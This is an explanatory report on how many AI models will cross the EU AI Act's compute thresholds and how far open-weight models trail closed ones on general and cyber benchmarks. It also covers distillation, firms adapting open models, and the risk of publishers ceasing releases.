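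Arcee's Trinity Large used 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in January 2026. One of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models had already used about twice that by March 2022, so this small developer was nearly four years behind in training compute.

### Why a fixed threshold captures more models each year

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category that includes models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will pass this and other thresholds. They project the total compute used for AI, assign 30–40% of it to training models for release, and divide that among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. Their median forecasts are:

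| Models | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total above 10²⁵ FLOP by year's end | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 |
| New that year above 10²⁵ FLOP | 22 | 32 | 40 | 48 |
| Total above 10²⁶ FLOP by year's end | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 |
| New that year within a factor of ten of the largest | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

The 90% range for 2028 is 103–306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 45–148 above 10²⁶.

A calculation explains the difference between the second and last rows. In the historical data, each tenfold band of training compute received about ten times as much compute in total as the band below it. Each model in the band also used about ten times as much, so every band contained about the same number of models. Suppose that developers release 15 models a year in each band and that the largest run grows fourfold a year, which is about 0.6 bands on a logarithmic scale. A fixed threshold then falls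 another 0.6 bands below the largest run each year, so about nine more new models exceed it than the year before (15 × 0.6), compared with an increase of eight to ten in the forecast. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run always has one band above it, so about 15 new models exceed it every year.

Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* counted two models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP in 2017, 32 by 2022 and 127 by 2024. As computation gets cheaper, smaller developers can also reach a fixed threshold. If the price-performance of purchased hardware kept improving 1.49-fold a year from 2024, a final training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost less than $3 million by the end of 2028, though recent hardware rental prices have not followed that trend.

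Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a different method but gives a similar result. It projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 to 80 across scenarios) and over 200 by the start of 2030.

There is little evidence yet to test either forecast. Kumar and Manning's model reproduces the counts for 2020–2023 within its 90% ranges, but they fitted it to data from those years. By the end of 2025, published estimates put three models above 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok-3, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4). Three is the bottom of the forecast range of 3 to 11, but leading laboratories may have trained other models above that threshold without disclosing enough for an estimate.

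The forecasts also count models, while the law applies to developers. In Epoch AI's 2025 list, each developer had almost three models on average. At that ratio, 165 models would come from about 60 developers. The EU's rules would not cover some of these developers, because they offer their models only in other countries, but could cover firms that modify someone else's model.

A relative threshold would keep the regulator's workload steady, but it could stop covering a model that is still dangerous once larger models appear. The regulator would also have to know the size of the largest run, which outsiders have struggled to estimate since early 2025.

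### How researchers measure capability lag

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date when the leading model was not clearly better. The lag for that day was the time since that date.

Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI resampled the test results many times and recalculated every model's score. It treated an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older leading model in at least 5% of the samples. This threshold is lenient, and when Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

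Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when Moonshot released it on 20 April. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on 18 November, with a score of 153.5. Under the stricter rule, K2.6 was therefore five months behind at its release, and the lag kept growing until a better open-weight model appeared.

The average difference in score was 8 points, with a 90% range of 7 to 11. The frontier has been rising about 14 points a year, so 8 points is roughly seven months of progress. That lag is closer to the stricter estimate than to the headline figure.

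In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking ability. The institute tested two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography. GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro about as well as one from five months earlier.

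AISI also tested the models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released just under seven months before it. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best closed model of its time. AISI's headline range of 4–7 months therefore seems to understate V4-Pro's lag on this test. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer tests of this kind.

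Several other groups have measured the lag with different tests. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), combines tests of software, science, mathematics and hacking. CAISI used a similar approach for DeepSeek V4 Pro. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on task length, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports results from a test in which models interpret photos of half-built furniture.

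| Measure | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI's capabilities index | Best available, early 2026 | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2, V4-Pro | 4 and 5 months |
| Task length (Mozilla) | Fitted trend | about 4.4 months |
| General ability (CAISI) | GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
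| Simulated network attack (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| Furniture assembly (Epoch AI) | Best available | about 7 months |
| General ability (CAISI) | V4 Pro | about 8 months |

These results all show a lag of several months, but they differ on whether it is shrinking. AISI's figure fell from the 6–10 months its internal tests had found for models from most of 2025. Epoch AI's average rose slightly from its earlier figure of three months, which covered January 2023 to October 2025.

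### Whether the tests flatter followers

Developers can tune their models to do well on public tests, and followers may do this more than leaders. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't see. It concludes that public tests underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same correction applies to Epoch AI's four-month figure, the lag would be nearly eight months.

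CAISI's results support the same conclusion. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions, they scored 91.4% and 95.5%. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2 ranked between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding ability, but on PortBench it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

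These tests also differ in difficulty, which may explain part of the apparent effect of privacy. As the theory of bounded measures predicts, two models can't be far apart on a test that both have nearly mastered. On ExploitBench, a public but much harder test of hacking ability, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%.

Private tests can also exaggerate the gap. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's scores. This probably doesn't explain CAISI's results, because CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two tests.

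### What the leaders have not released

Epoch AI acknowledges that leading laboratories do not always release their best models. If a laboratory keeps a model to itself for three months and a follower publishes its own immediately, a measured lag of four months means the real lead is seven. Four months is still the right figure for a firm that only wants to use the best model available, since it can't use the unreleased one. The seven-month lead matters more for judging who can train such a model.

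A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability when the leading models improve quickly. Two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. AISI warned that the 4–7 month result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, beat the best American models at building web pages in tests by the evaluation company Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it far behind on hacking tasks. It averaged 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. On ExploitBench, those models gained the ability to run any code on the target in about 20 of 41 tasks, and K3 in none. K3 was still clearly better than GLM-5.2,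 which had come out a month earlier and averaged 11 steps in the network attack.

### Distillation as a shortcut

Distillation could explain why K3 is stronger in general knowledge and coding than in hacking. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that these outputs would improve K3's general knowledge and coding but contain few examples of advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block requests for it.

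The explanation is plausible, but the test results don't confirm it. An honest follower might also do worst on the newest and hardest skills, since these need the most specialised training.

Followers can also save compute without distillation, much as OpenAI did when GPT-5 matched Grok 4. K2.5 came out almost six months after GPT-5 and used about an eleventh of the compute, but scored about as well on Epoch AI's index, given the uncertainty in both scores. Epoch AI's best guess is that better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance tenfold a year, which would account for a threefold saving over that time. The remaining factor of about four could come from distillation, but also from an error in the estimate of GPT-5's compute, which Epoch AI labels speculative.

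To the extent that followers rely on distillation, their short lag depends on the leaders continuing to train new models and sell access to them. Copying a model's outputs can quickly bring a developer close to that model's capability, but it is a poor way to surpass it. If leading laboratories restricted access or detected the copying, the capability lag could grow towards the much longer compute lag.

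### Adapting a model instead of training one

Firms that can't train a large model from scratch can download one and adapt it. Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, used to rent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights*, reports that Harvey's gross margin fell from about 50% at the start of the year to −50% by June (costs of $1.50 per dollar of revenue) as customers used its AI agents more. In August, Harvey released its own model, made by further training Kimi K3. This and other changes in how it used AI made its margin positive again.

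Harvey's adapted version of K3 doesn't fully replace frontier models. Anthropic told investors that Harvey still needs Claude Opus for its hardest tasks, though Anthropic has an interest in saying so. Harvey is worth $15.6 billion, far more than a typical small firm, yet it adapted K3 instead of training a model from scratch. This suggests that training from scratch is unattractive for most firms.

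Abridge is building a medical model on one of Nvidia's open-weight models, and the customer service company Decagon handles 80% of queries with its own models. In a developer survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% of respondents used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both. These figures cover any kind of use, so the share who adapt models is probably smaller. Respondents were 12 percentage points less likely to get open models into finished products than closed ones, which Mozilla attributes to poor tools rather than weak models.

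Adapting the largest models takes many chips but little computation. Updating all 2.8 trillion of K3's parameters, at 16 bytes each, requires about 45 terabytes of memory, which would take 560 H100s. K3 uses only 104 billion parameters for each token, so training on a billion tokens would take 6.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or less than an hour on those chips at 40% utilisation. Renting them for a whole day at the October 2026 price would cost about $37,000, if a provider had that many available. A firm could reduce the hardware needed by updating only a small part of the model or choosing a smaller one.

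Running K3 costs more over time. Its parameters take up 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits each, enough to fill 18 H100s, which together rent for about $36,000 a month. A small firm can afford this more easily than a university group.

### Whether the publishers are small, and what happens if they stop

The developers of the best open-weight models are much smaller than the American leaders, but they are not small. According to CAISI, Z.ai earned $105 million in 2025 and had a market value of $65 billion in July 2026. DeepSeek is backed by a hedge fund, and Alibaba is one of China's largest companies. Their final training runs can still be cheap. K2.5's training compute would have cost about $8 million at Llama 3.1-405B's rate. The short capability lag therefore shows what well-funded followers can do with modest training runs, but it is weak evidence of what a 30-person company could do.

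Small firms depend on these developers continuing to publish their models. Some already keep their strongest models closed. Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus only as paid services, and Meta did the same with Muse Spark after years of publishing its Llama models. But Mozilla reports that a major American laboratory returned to open weights in the summer of 2026, and that the US government considered banning open models but decided against it.

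If the leading publishers stopped releasing models, firms could keep the ones they had already downloaded. Without improvements by the firms themselves, those models would fall further behind every month. If the gap widened by 14 points a year, the average gap on Epoch AI's index would grow from 8 points to 22 after one year.

The loss would be smaller if only some of them stopped. In May 2026, a firm without Chinese models could have used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which scores 140.8. That is slightly below o3-mini, a closed model from January 2025, so the firm would have been about 16 months behind. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to keep publishing models, because firms that run their own need chips.

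Without an open model or one of their own, firms would have to rent closed models from companies that may also compete with them. Anthropic cut off the coding company Windsurf while developing its own coding tool, and OpenAI moved to end its contract with Cursor, another coding company, after SpaceX bought Cursor.
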